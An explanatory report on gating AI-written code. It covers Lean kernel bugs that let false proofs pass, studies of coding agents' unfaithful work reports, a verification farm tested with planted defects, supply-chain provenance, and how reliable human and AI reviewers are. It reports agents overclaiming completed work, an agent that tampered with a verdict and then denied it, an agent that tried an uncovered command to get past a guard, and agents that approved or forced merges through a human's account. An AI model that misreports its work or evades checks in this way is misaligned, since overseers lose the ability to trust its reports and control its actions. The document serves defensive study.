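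A more serious problem with Lean emerged in July 2026, when its proof-checking kernel accepted Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim in number theory. Lean allows metaprograms, which are code that runs while Lean builds a project and can pass definitions directly to the kernel. According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), a malicious metaprogram could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

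The bug came from types with an unused parameter. Excerpts from the official postmortem, which the forum user skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explain that the kernel builds an auxiliary type from the definition of such a type. The unused parameter disappears, and the kernel never checked what the metaprogram had put in its place. Lean's ordinary front end does check it, so the attack works only by bypassing the front end. The developers had a fix an hour after the report.

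Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms, so the axiom check in Vero's grader would have let it through. Brossard advises anyone who relies on Lean for security to recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. (He wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, but Lean dates version 4.32.2 to 28 July.)

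A second checker is worth having if somebody wrote it independently and the gate keeps it up to date. The false disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, and Brossard concluded that rechecking hadn't been sufficient. But according to Lean's account, that version of nanoda was out of date, and the disproof had exploited a separate bug in it that the current version no longer had. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had adapted that part from the kernel.

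A week earlier, Lean had repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's August notes list five confirmed soundness bugs, including those two. Two of the five could get a false proof past even comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a faulty string function could make Lean accept a very short false proof, with no bug in the kernel. According to Brossard, de Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." The same ability helps to find and repair these bugs, but a gate remains exposed to them until its kernel is updated.

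### What to publish with each accept

A bare "accepted" hides all of these differences. The gate should instead publish a record of which code it covered, which specification it used and what it took on trust. For the echo server, the record might look like this:

```
code           echo server, build 4f1c09
proved         reply function, against echo specification v3
tested only    network reader, 20,000 random messages
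not checked    timing, memory use, file access
trusted        verifier 2.4, solver 5.3, compiler 17.1,
               operating system
```

When a bug like Lean's becomes public, a team can use the recorded version numbers to find the programs it accepted using the faulty version and check them again with the repaired one. If somebody finds a mistake in version 3 of the specification, the team also needs to know which programs passed against it.

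The record should come from the run itself. If libcrux's status file had come from the build, it would have listed the slow modules as unchecked. The record should also be detailed enough for someone calling a particular function to see whether that function was verified. libcrux's documentation now marks each component with a badge, which is an improvement. But one badge means that "most (or all)" of the default code is verified, so the function that handles an attacker's input may not be. Philipp's system goes further and attaches a trust manifest, a list of everything that remains trusted, to each of its products.

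With such a record, a reviewer can follow untrusted data through the program and find the first code without a proof that handles it. In lean-zip, the reviewer would have found this immediately, because the unproven archive parser reads the attacker's header before any of the verified decompression code runs.

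## How is the gate kept independent of the AI that writes the code?

A record of what the gate checked is worth little if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the record. Agents report on their own work at the end of most tasks, and several studies have compared these reports with logs of what the agents did.

### Why an agent's own evidence is weak

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

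Often the evidence is real but applies to the wrong version or copy of the code. One agent pushed a repair and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy service was still running an older version without the repair. Another agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". A gate that accepts a test log from an agent runs the same risk, because the log may come from an earlier version of the code.

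Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though reading one distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

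An agent's admission of failure seems to be more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents built other agents, found nine reports that conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did. Based on this small sample, a sensible rule would be for the gate to escalate when an agent reports that it couldn't prove something, and to ignore the report and run the checks when an agent reports that they all passed.

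Tests that an AI writes for AI-written code are also weak evidence that the code is correct. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written test suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even after correction and with an explicit description of the intended behaviour. The study kept only the faults that were hardest to catch, so such suites should catch a larger share of ordinary faults.

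Sometimes evidence is missing and nobody notices. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that AI agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A separate report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 5 of 20 checks crash and the other 15 pass, such a report shows 100% instead of 75%. The gate therefore needs its own list of the checks that should run. The operator also learned to test the checks by recreating a failure and confirming that the right check caught it.

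### How the verification farm works

Philipp's verification farm is a set of rules and tools for producing verified software with untrusted agents. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code and proofs, and nothing an agent reports about its own work counts as evidence. The farm mainly produces programs that check certificates, which are step-by-step proofs that a solver can attach to an answer of "unsatisfiable".

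A human decides what to build and checks whether each specification matches that intent. The specifications total about 5,100 lines, including a second version for the verifier Verus. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle theories and Rust, so the human reads roughly 4% of the total.

Other agents also review each specification for counterexamples, and each one they find becomes a test that the finished program must reject. One specification, for a program that checks part of Verus's translation into solver queries, went through six reviews and failed four of them. The program built on it reported full success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer got the whole chain to accept a false proof.

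The specification is frozen after the reviews. The environment prevents the agents that write the code from changing the specification, so the freeze doesn't depend on them following instructions. An agent can report, with evidence, that the specification is unworkable, but somebody else has to resolve the conflict.

For most kinds of certificate, the farm has two checkers. Isabelle generates a slow one directly from the proved definitions, and agents write a fast one in Rust and verify it with Verus. Different agents work on each checker, in separate copies of the project. When the farm checks the solver queries behind a Verus proof, it normally counts a query as certified only if both checkers accept its certificate. Both accepted the certificates for 3,710 of the 3,726 queries. The other 16 involved bit-level arithmetic, for which the farm has only one checker, which accepted all 16.

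A second checker adds less protection the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each wrongly accepts one false certificate in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept about one false certificate in a million. If half of each checker's errors are shared, both accept one in 2,000, so adding the second checker only halves the risk.

The farm's checkers aren't fully independent. The agents that wrote the fast checkers had read the Isabelle definitions, and nearly all the agents ran on the same model. Philipp argues that shared mistakes in proofs matter less because different tools check the proofs. Nothing similar protects the specifications, the reviews or the code that reads input files. He suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair.

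Before new work joins the main project, a separate agent starts from a clean copy and runs every check again. It rebuilds the program and compares it byte for byte with the first agent's build. It also reruns the tests and often adds a counterexample of its own. Rerunning the checks in the first agent's folder would be less useful because it might still contain an edited test or a program compiled from older code.

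Philipp lists cases caught at this stage or by other independent tests, and the first agent's checks had passed in all of them. Reviewers made 18 deliberately faulty versions of one input reader, and 15 passed the agents' original tests. Three of those 15 could have led to a false result. The agents needed 101 new tests to catch all 18. The agent that reruns the checks can also make mistakes. In one comparison, it used the wrong file names and compared nothing, though it noticed and reported this.

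Finally, each product gets a trust manifest that lists each item that remains trusted and the reason for trusting it. It includes every command that makes a prover accept something without proof. A tool compares the manifest with the code and fails if they differ. A similar tool would probably have caught the `pragma Assume` commands in the earlier SPARK project, where a human had to find them.

Besides compilers and proof kernels, the manifest covers about 8,500 lines of code that read input, run the checkers or print results, and about 1,400 lines of tools that enforce the farm's rules. No human has read the code that reads input. The farm relies instead on second implementations and deliberately altered versions to expose its faults.

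Checking all 3,726 queries took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus took to verify the same code, but for one checker it took seven times as long as the original verification. A team could accept that delay for a small parser, but perhaps not for every change to a large program.

### Testing the gates with seeded defects

Philipp then tested whether the farm's gates would stop defects that someone had planted on purpose:

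| Class of defect | Planted | Passed at first | Passed after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof | 5 | 0 | no fix needed |
| Fault in the translation to solver queries | 39 | 0 | no fix needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden bypass of the prover | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Tampering with the printed verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers stopped all five false proofs. That is a small sample, but each checker also has a proof that it never accepts a false certificate, so the result mainly confirms that this proof applies to the program that runs. The 39 translation faults are weaker evidence than they look, because 36 of them came from the translation checker's own test suite.

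The rest of the farm did much worse. In the last four classes, 14 of 17 defects got through. The test exposed six gaps, all in the tools and procedures that enforce the farm's rules. In three cases, a safeguard existed but didn't cover everything it was supposed to. In the other three, a safeguard was missing:

- Nothing looked for tests that cannot fail.
- Nothing required the translation check to run. It ran only because the agents' instructions mentioned it, and it had never run on one of the three fast checkers.
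- The manifest listed the code that prints the verdict but didn't fix its contents.

After repairs, the gates stopped every planted defect. A change to a checker now also needs a translation report for that exact version of the code.

These results have two important limits. First, Philipp knew the catalogue of defects in advance and wrote the repairs for it. He had initially told agents to deceive the gates in ways of their own choosing, but the models' safety training made them refuse or stop. One agent had already tampered with the printed verdict, and it stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Second, a repair that stops the known variants of a defect may not stop a new one. The first repair for this kind of tampering stopped the agent's change but not two variants from a reviewer outside the farm. A second repair stopped all three.

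The other limit is that the guards run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so they can stop mistakes and the shortcuts in the catalogue, but not an agent that deliberately disables them. Even a cooperative agent may try to get around a guard. In one case, the agent coordinating the work was only tidying up when a guard blocked it from deleting a leftover branch. It tried another command that the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system had to stop it.

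A gate should therefore run under an account, and preferably on a machine, that the agent can't change. Philipp leaves this to future work.

### Behaviour that the specification permits

Even if all these safeguards worked perfectly, a defect that made one of the farm's checkers reject some valid proofs would still pass, because the checker's specification requires only that it never accept a bad proof. Philipp notes that only 14 worked examples and the benchmarks test whether the checker accepts what it should.

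Suppose the echo server's specification were "if the server replies, the reply is the payload, and the message was valid". An agent could then write a server that refuses all messages from one customer. The proof would succeed because the server never sends a wrong reply. A second checker would accept the proof, a clean rerun would give the same result, and the frozen specification would be unchanged. The gate would correctly report that the code meets its specification.

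The original four-line specification rules this out because it also states when the server must reply. A reviewer should ask what the code must never do and what it must always do. Running the code in isolation can limit the damage, but the person who reviews the specification still has to decide which unlisted behaviour the author would have objected to, because a machine can't.

### Making the verdict binding at deployment

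A correct verdict doesn't help if the program that is deployed differs from the one the gate checked. The farm's manifests don't yet prevent this, because nobody outside the agents' environment signs them or ties them to a particular program file.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework now at version 1.2, describes how to make that connection. When a build service turns source code into a program, it also produces a record called provenance, which lists the source and the build process. The record contains the program's digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, which no longer matches if anyone changes a single byte of the file.

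SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero. At level 1, provenance exists but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps that the project defines. An AI agent that writes code may also be able to edit those steps, and at level 2 a changed build script might be able to reach the key and sign false provenance. Level 3 doesn't protect against a compromised build service.

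A signature is useful only if somebody checks it before using the program. The verification rules in SLSA's Build track therefore require the verifier to compare the program's digest with the one in the record and check that a trusted service signed the record. The verifier should also confirm that the source came from the expected repository and that the build used the expected settings, and reject any settings it doesn't recognise.

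The gate can publish its own verdict in a similar form. Under the format in SLSA's *Verification summary*, a simplified record for the echo server might look like this:

```
program     echo server, digest 5678...
verifier    boundary gate
policy      boundary rules v7, digest 1234...
evidence    build provenance, proof result, review record
result      PASSED
signed by   boundary gate's key
```

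The format allows only PASSED or FAILED, so a gate that escalates a change can withhold the record until a reviewer decides. Until then, the program has no valid verdict. The recipient must also check that the signer is authorized to sign for that verifier. Otherwise, an agent with any valid key could sign a verdict as the gate.

These records don't show that the code is good. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality from its scope, so the policy must also require the proof result or the tests.

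Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (May 2024) describes a system that enforces such records for Borg, the software that starts and manages programs on Google's clusters. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work at Google, still presented Binary Authorization as the company's practice in November 2025.

Google designed the system to stop any one employee, or anyone who has stolen an employee's account, from changing production software alone. An AI agent with access to the code poses much the same problem. Each service has a policy that defines which code and settings it may run. The default policy requires both to come from the official repository, which generally means an engineer other than the author has reviewed them. It also requires the program to have signed provenance. Changes to the policy must be reviewed too.

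When someone tries to start a program, Borg checks it against the service's policy. If the program passes, Borg starts it and issues a certificate that the program can use to identify itself to other services. If the program's provenance is missing, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person deploying it has permission. Services with access to user data must have this protection, while those without sensitive data can have looser rules.

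At least once a day, the system also compares running programs with the latest policies. After a discovery like the bug in Lean's kernel, a team could change its policy to require the repaired version, and the daily check would find the running programs that don't comply. The check only notifies their owners, so somebody still has to replace the programs.

Google also allows an emergency override, because an outage may require running unreviewed code or the authorization system may fail. The developer has to give a reason, and the system logs the event with a reference to the code and alerts the security team and the service's owners. At a trust boundary, an alert may come too late to prevent a leak, so an AI agent shouldn't be able to use the override by itself.

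The highest level of SLSA's Source track requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval doesn't count. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. An agent's code therefore needs approval from one other person if a developer uploads it under their own name, and from two people if the agent uploads it itself. Reviewers must approve the final version, so an agent can't add anything after the review.

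An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from this rule, but only if no one person acting alone can influence its identity or code. A gate that runs fixed checks on a protected machine could meet that condition. A coding agent is much less likely to meet it, because a stranger may be able to change its behaviour by writing text that it later reads.

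## How well do people review what a gate passes to them?

SLSA's rule that two trusted persons must agree to a change helps only if they can tell a good change from a bad one, and the same is true of any gate that escalates. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes, as Philipp does, that people read only the specification.

In what Hickey calls "zero human code review", an agent writes the code and the proof, and the reviewer sees only the changed lines of a module's public specification. Before the reviewer opens the change, automatic checks confirm that the proof rests on no unproved assumptions, that some input satisfies the precondition, and that the proof fails when a tool inserts faults in the code. Another agent turns the original plain-language request into example inputs and outputs, which the specification must imply. In one of the paper's examples,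 a message-routing program, the reviewer reads 15 lines and skips 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof.

Those figures are illustrative. Hickey estimates that the method would save more than 90% of reviewers' attention, but nobody has measured this yet. Hickey's own project does run checks of this kind daily. An experiment on how well people understand such specifications is still being planned. This experiment matters most because the proposal depends on the reviewer noticing when one of the 15 lines is wrong.

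### Can programmers spot a wrong specification?

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a similar kind of review with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an English description and an AI-written assertion, a one-line postcondition that should hold for every correct result. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was too.

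They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so on the incorrect ones they did no better than a coin. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. To see how little such a review is worth, suppose 20% of the assertions that reach a reviewer are wrong. The share of approved assertions that are wrong is then

0.2 × 0.51 / (0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.74) ≈ 15%

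so an approval lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 15%. (The cost rule's example assumed a reviewer who misses half of the defects, which turns out to be about right here. It also assumed that the reviewer never rejects correct work, and these participants rejected 26% of the correct assertions.)

The largest gap came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The faulty assertion rebuilt the answer from the first list but kept its repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function.

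The study counted an assertion as incorrect only if, like this one, it rejected some correct result. Assertions that are too weak are the greater danger at a trust boundary, but the study covered them only indirectly, by having participants rate how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For the correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the share of bugs that the assertion could catch, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That seems like weak support for Kaufman and Murali's conclusion that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness.

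One assertion in the paper shows how easy such a gap is to miss. It is for a function that determines whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion checks the result only when the function returns true, so a function that always returns false would pass.

Explaining the assertions in English didn't measurably improve participants' accuracy, even when the explanations were exact, though Kaufman and Murali had predicted that it would. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. Neither years of programming nor practice in writing assertions predicted who would do well.

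In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an input on which it failed. But in 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected a fault and used the input to confirm it. They rarely looked for a failing input when the assertion seemed fine. Of the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition, 7 were wrong, out of 11 wrong answers in total.

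The experiment doesn't refute Hickey's proposal. It had no comparison group that reviewed code, and people might do even worse with 350 lines of code than with 15 lines of specification. The participants also had none of Hickey's automatic checks, such as planted faults, which would probably have exposed an assertion that ignores half of the answers. But the functions were textbook exercises with clear descriptions next to them, which makes them easier to judge than a permission system. The results at least count against accepting a specification just because somebody has read it and found it plausible.

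### Do reviewers get less careful with practice?

In most projects, people still review code, if they review anything. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed any sign of a human. (A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without a comment.)

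Much of this has to do with the repositories rather than neglect of AI-written code. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The kind of participation differed, though. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human changes. A team that measures oversight by counting comments would include these instructions.

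Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used the same collection of pull requests to follow individual reviewers over seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent changes, 11,429 reviews in all, and compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share of reviews that requested changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

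Comparing the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, partly because the halves are closer together than the first and last tenths. While 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues call this habituation, meaning that reviewers stop looking closely after many uneventful reviews. Approval would also rise if the changes had become easier to approve, and they tried to rule this out in several ways:

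- The typical size of the agents' changes stayed flat, so reviewers weren't simply getting smaller ones.
- For each reviewer, a statistical model predicted approval from both the number of earlier reviews and the date. The number of reviews mattered and the date hardly did.
- Approval of human changes in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose. Reviewers therefore hadn't become more lenient in general.

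The last comparison is the most convincing, although it compares whole groups and doesn't follow individuals. The statistical model is weaker than it looks. Half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's review count rises with the date, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Size is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a one-line change to a permission check can be harder to judge than 300 lines of documentation.

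The main problem is that nobody measured the quality of the code. Suppose an agent's defect rate falls from 20% to 10% over the seven months, perhaps because its model improved or because developers learned which tasks to give it. A reviewer who reads every line as carefully as before will then approve more changes and write fewer comments, because there are fewer problems to find. This reviewer's approvals and comments would look the same as those of someone who had stopped reading. Yu and colleagues treat fewer comments as evidence of less inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find a problem. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

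By contrast, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that people in 300 open-source projects exchanged 11.8% more rounds of review comments over AI-written code than over human-written code. They may have scrutinized the AI-written code more closely, or agents may just have needed to be told more often what to change.

Habituation is plausible but not proved. It is a particular concern for a deployment gate because the gate removes the obvious defects before a person sees anything. In the earlier cost example, 2.6% of the escalated changes were defective, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right about 97% of the time. A team that reviews 10 changes a day would see a defect roughly every four working days.

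### What reviewers say they rely on

Reviewers say they are wary of AI-written changes. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of practitioners said they had less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones, and 61.1% said they demanded more evidence before approving them. In the GitHub records, however, by June 2025 reviewers approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than human ones in the same repositories. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the survey was answered by different people more than a year later, but they make it risky to assume that reviewers are as wary in practice as they say they are.

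The survey is more useful for showing what evidence persuades people. For human-written changes, the most common reason to stop checking and approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written changes, 23.8% chose this reason, and 55.2% chose having reasoned through all the critical cases themselves. That is understandable, since the agent may have written the tests too. But Kaufman and Murali's participants were also reasoning through the cases when they missed half of the faulty assertions.

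Reviewers were also more concerned about ownership when an AI wrote the code. The share who would stop a review because nobody clearly owned the change was 29.3% for AI-written changes and 14.6% for human ones. Labeling code as AI-written may not be enough to change how people review it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex.

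### What an approval record proves

Even a careful review leaves only a short record. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined such records at Bashi AI, a London start-up that analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents. Manji leads its engineering team of three and ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account.

From 3 October 2026, a change could enter the main branch only if an account other than the author's had approved the final version and the required tests had passed. Manji checked GitHub's records for the 263 merges up to 16 October, excluding those by an update bot, and all of them met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through the lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, so an auditor would see two people when agents may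 have both written and approved the change.

Manji had personally made some of these decisions and had an agent pass them on, but had left others to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 approvals lacked a human review.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approving account | Whose login submitted the approval | Whether a person or an agent decided |
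| Approved version | Which code the approval applies to | Whether anyone read that code |
| Test result and time | Whether the required test passed before the merge | What that test contained at the time |
| Merging account | Whose login merged the change | Who or what gave the instruction |

The other 192 merges were approved from the two engineers' accounts, but these weren't purely human reviews either. One engineer said review agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the review, while the engineer checked their findings and made the decision. The engineer read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". A person who works this way may well miss whatever the agents missed.

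Both engineers said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines, such as real data or boundary values. In one case, the automatic tests had passed, but a test failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Reviews that only confirmed what the automatic tests already showed added little. (With two respondents, whose manager wrote the study, these answers are illustrations and not much more.)

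The records can also hide a reviewer's reservations. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and they were merged without the fix.

Before 3 October, the agents could bypass the gate because the lead's account had permission to change the gate's settings. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. On 1 October, while enforcement was off for an emergency, a merge script read the wrong status field and recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three of them had failed, and no test run for the fourth had started before it was merged.

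### Amazon and the senior sign-off rule

One response to doubts about reviewers is to use more senior ones. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was about to do this after a series of outages in its online shop. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) counted four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out, and repeated the Financial Times's report that somebody had deleted the reference to AI from the meeting document. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, an email from the senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly described new safeguards, including a rule that senior engineers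 would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Amazon denied this. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the report of new approval requirements "false".

The two accounts of the outages conflict less than they seem to, because the briefing note covered several months and Amazon's statement covers incidents from about a week. They do contradict each other on the sign-off rule. Managers may have proposed the rule and then dropped it, but no public source confirms this.

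Neither account offers any evidence on whether such a rule would work. Kaufman and Murali found no link between experience and accuracy, although experience surely matters more in a large system that a senior engineer knows well than it did in their short exercises. The rule would also give the smallest group of engineers the most changes to review. If Amazon's account is right, a senior engineer who read only the proposed change could easily have missed the problem, because the mistake was in the wiki.

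### Designing the handoff

When a gate escalates a change, it chooses what the reviewer sees first. Suppose an agent has narrowed the echo server's contract so that it covers only well-formed messages. The gate could hand over this:

```
changed clause   before: refuse if the length is wrong
                 now:    no rule if the length is wrong
example          00 02 "hello"
                 before: must refuse
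                 now:    any reply allowed
not covered      network reader, 40 changed lines
question         Should this message still be refused?
```

The example is probably the most valuable line. The programmers who thought aloud used failing inputs mainly to confirm a suspicion, so a reviewer who suspects nothing may never construct one. A solver can find one by searching for a message on which the old and new clauses differ. If the gate has a counterexample to the code itself, it can show the message, the required response and the actual response. Nobody has tested this format on escalated changes. The closest evidence is the TiCoder study, in which choosing between concrete outputs made developers' judgements much more accurate.

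Hickey's idea of showing only the changed clause is also untested. The wording of the clause may matter. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people did best on assertions they could compare with the description piece by piece. They did better when an assertion checked types or stated an arithmetic equality, and somewhat worse when it had the form "if this, then that". These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they are hints at most, but they suggest writing one short clause for each sentence of the requirement, even if a single formula would cover them all.

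English summaries are the only part of the handoff that anyone has tested directly, and the result was discouraging. Any summary the gate includes should mention every condition in the clause, because incomplete summaries caused the harm.

The reviewer also needs a list of the changed code that no specification covers, because no machine has checked that code. The two engineers' experience suggests running it on real data or boundary values before reading it, but this approach is also untested.

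Finally, the gate should offer only approval or refusal. A conditional approval should count as a refusal until someone meets the condition. Manji recommends this, along with separate accounts for agents and a rule that only approvals from a list of named people count. Bashi AI had not tried these measures when the study ended.

The volume of review also needs limits. Many have been proposed, but there have been no trials. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rate alongside later defects. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* wanted changes of limited scope, evidence beyond the automatic tests, a named owner and controls on the queue. Some projects already impose such conditions. The paper cites a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories had AI policies, and 74%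 of those policies required human involvement.

A gate can also spare people from reviewing the same code twice. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals in under three weeks because the code had changed after the review. In 29 of these cases, the new commit only updated the branch from main. An engineer described the effort of approving an unchanged change again as "close to zero", which is sensible but also gets people used to approving without reading. SLSA requires approval of the final version, so the gate can't keep the old approval, but it could show the reviewer exactly what has changed since then, even if nothing has. When a prover runs out of time, Hickey would ask the engineer for a one-line hint or a smaller specification, and would never have people debug the proof.

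### Measuring reviewers with known defects

A team can't learn from any of these measures how many defects its reviewers miss. It can estimate this by planting changes with known defects among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Bugs from the project's own history would be good ones to plant, since someone missed them before. The gate must block every planted change, even if a reviewer approves it.

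A useful estimate of reviewers' catch rate can take months to collect. If they catch 5 of 10 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 19% to 81%. If they catch 50 of 100, it narrows to 40–60%. For a team that handles 10 reviews a day, planting one defect a day takes up a tenth of its capacity and produces 100 results in about five months. That is enough data to use a team-wide miss rate in the cost rule, but not separate rates for each reviewer or kind of defect.

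The same numbers could be used to answer the question Yu and colleagues had to leave open. If reviewers approve more changes over time but still catch as many planted defects, the code has probably improved and their trust is justified. If they catch fewer, they have become less careful. Planted defects might also keep reviewers alert. If one in ten changes contained a planted defect, a reviewer in the cost example would meet a defect about once in 8 reviews instead of once in 39.

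Kaufman and Murali's experiment used this principle, with known right and wrong answers, but in a survey that took about an hour. Philipp planted defects to test a gate rather than the people who review what it passes to them. None of the studies here tested reviewers this way in a working queue.

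## Can a second AI take over the review?

If human reviewers are scarce and miss about half of the defects, one remedy is to have a second AI review the first one's code. Many teams already do this. At the company that told its engineers to double their pull requests, He and colleagues found that within months automated review covered more pull requests than human review.

Anthropic runs an AI reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests but doesn't let it approve changes. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer tripled in a year, and the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, and that a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. These figures come from the vendor and don't show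 how many defects the tool missed.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

As with the verification farm's two checkers, a second reviewer adds less the more its mistakes coincide with the first's. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of defects and their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If both reviewers miss exactly the same defects, the share missed is still 20% and the money spent on the second review is wasted. Real pairs usually fall in between.

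The author and the reviewer can share blind spots too. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that AI review without an executable specification is circular, because the reviewer can compare the code only with itself. If both models come from the same family, they also learned from much the same data. A reviewer without the specification can't tell that the tolerant echo server is wrong, because the rule it breaks appears nowhere in the code. The reviewer sees a tidy function that checks whether at least *n* bytes have arrived and returns *n* of them, and anyone with Heartbleed in mind might well praise it.

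Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the overlap between two reviewers. The material was 30 code files, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about

150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54

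and with the greatest possible overlap, 86. The real figure is about a third of the way from independence to complete overlap. With that much overlap, the two reviewers who each miss 20% would jointly miss 9 or 10%.

Opus and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two Opus reviews found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. The measurements are also rough. A program matched findings to errors by line number and keyword, and Opus found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds on the same material.

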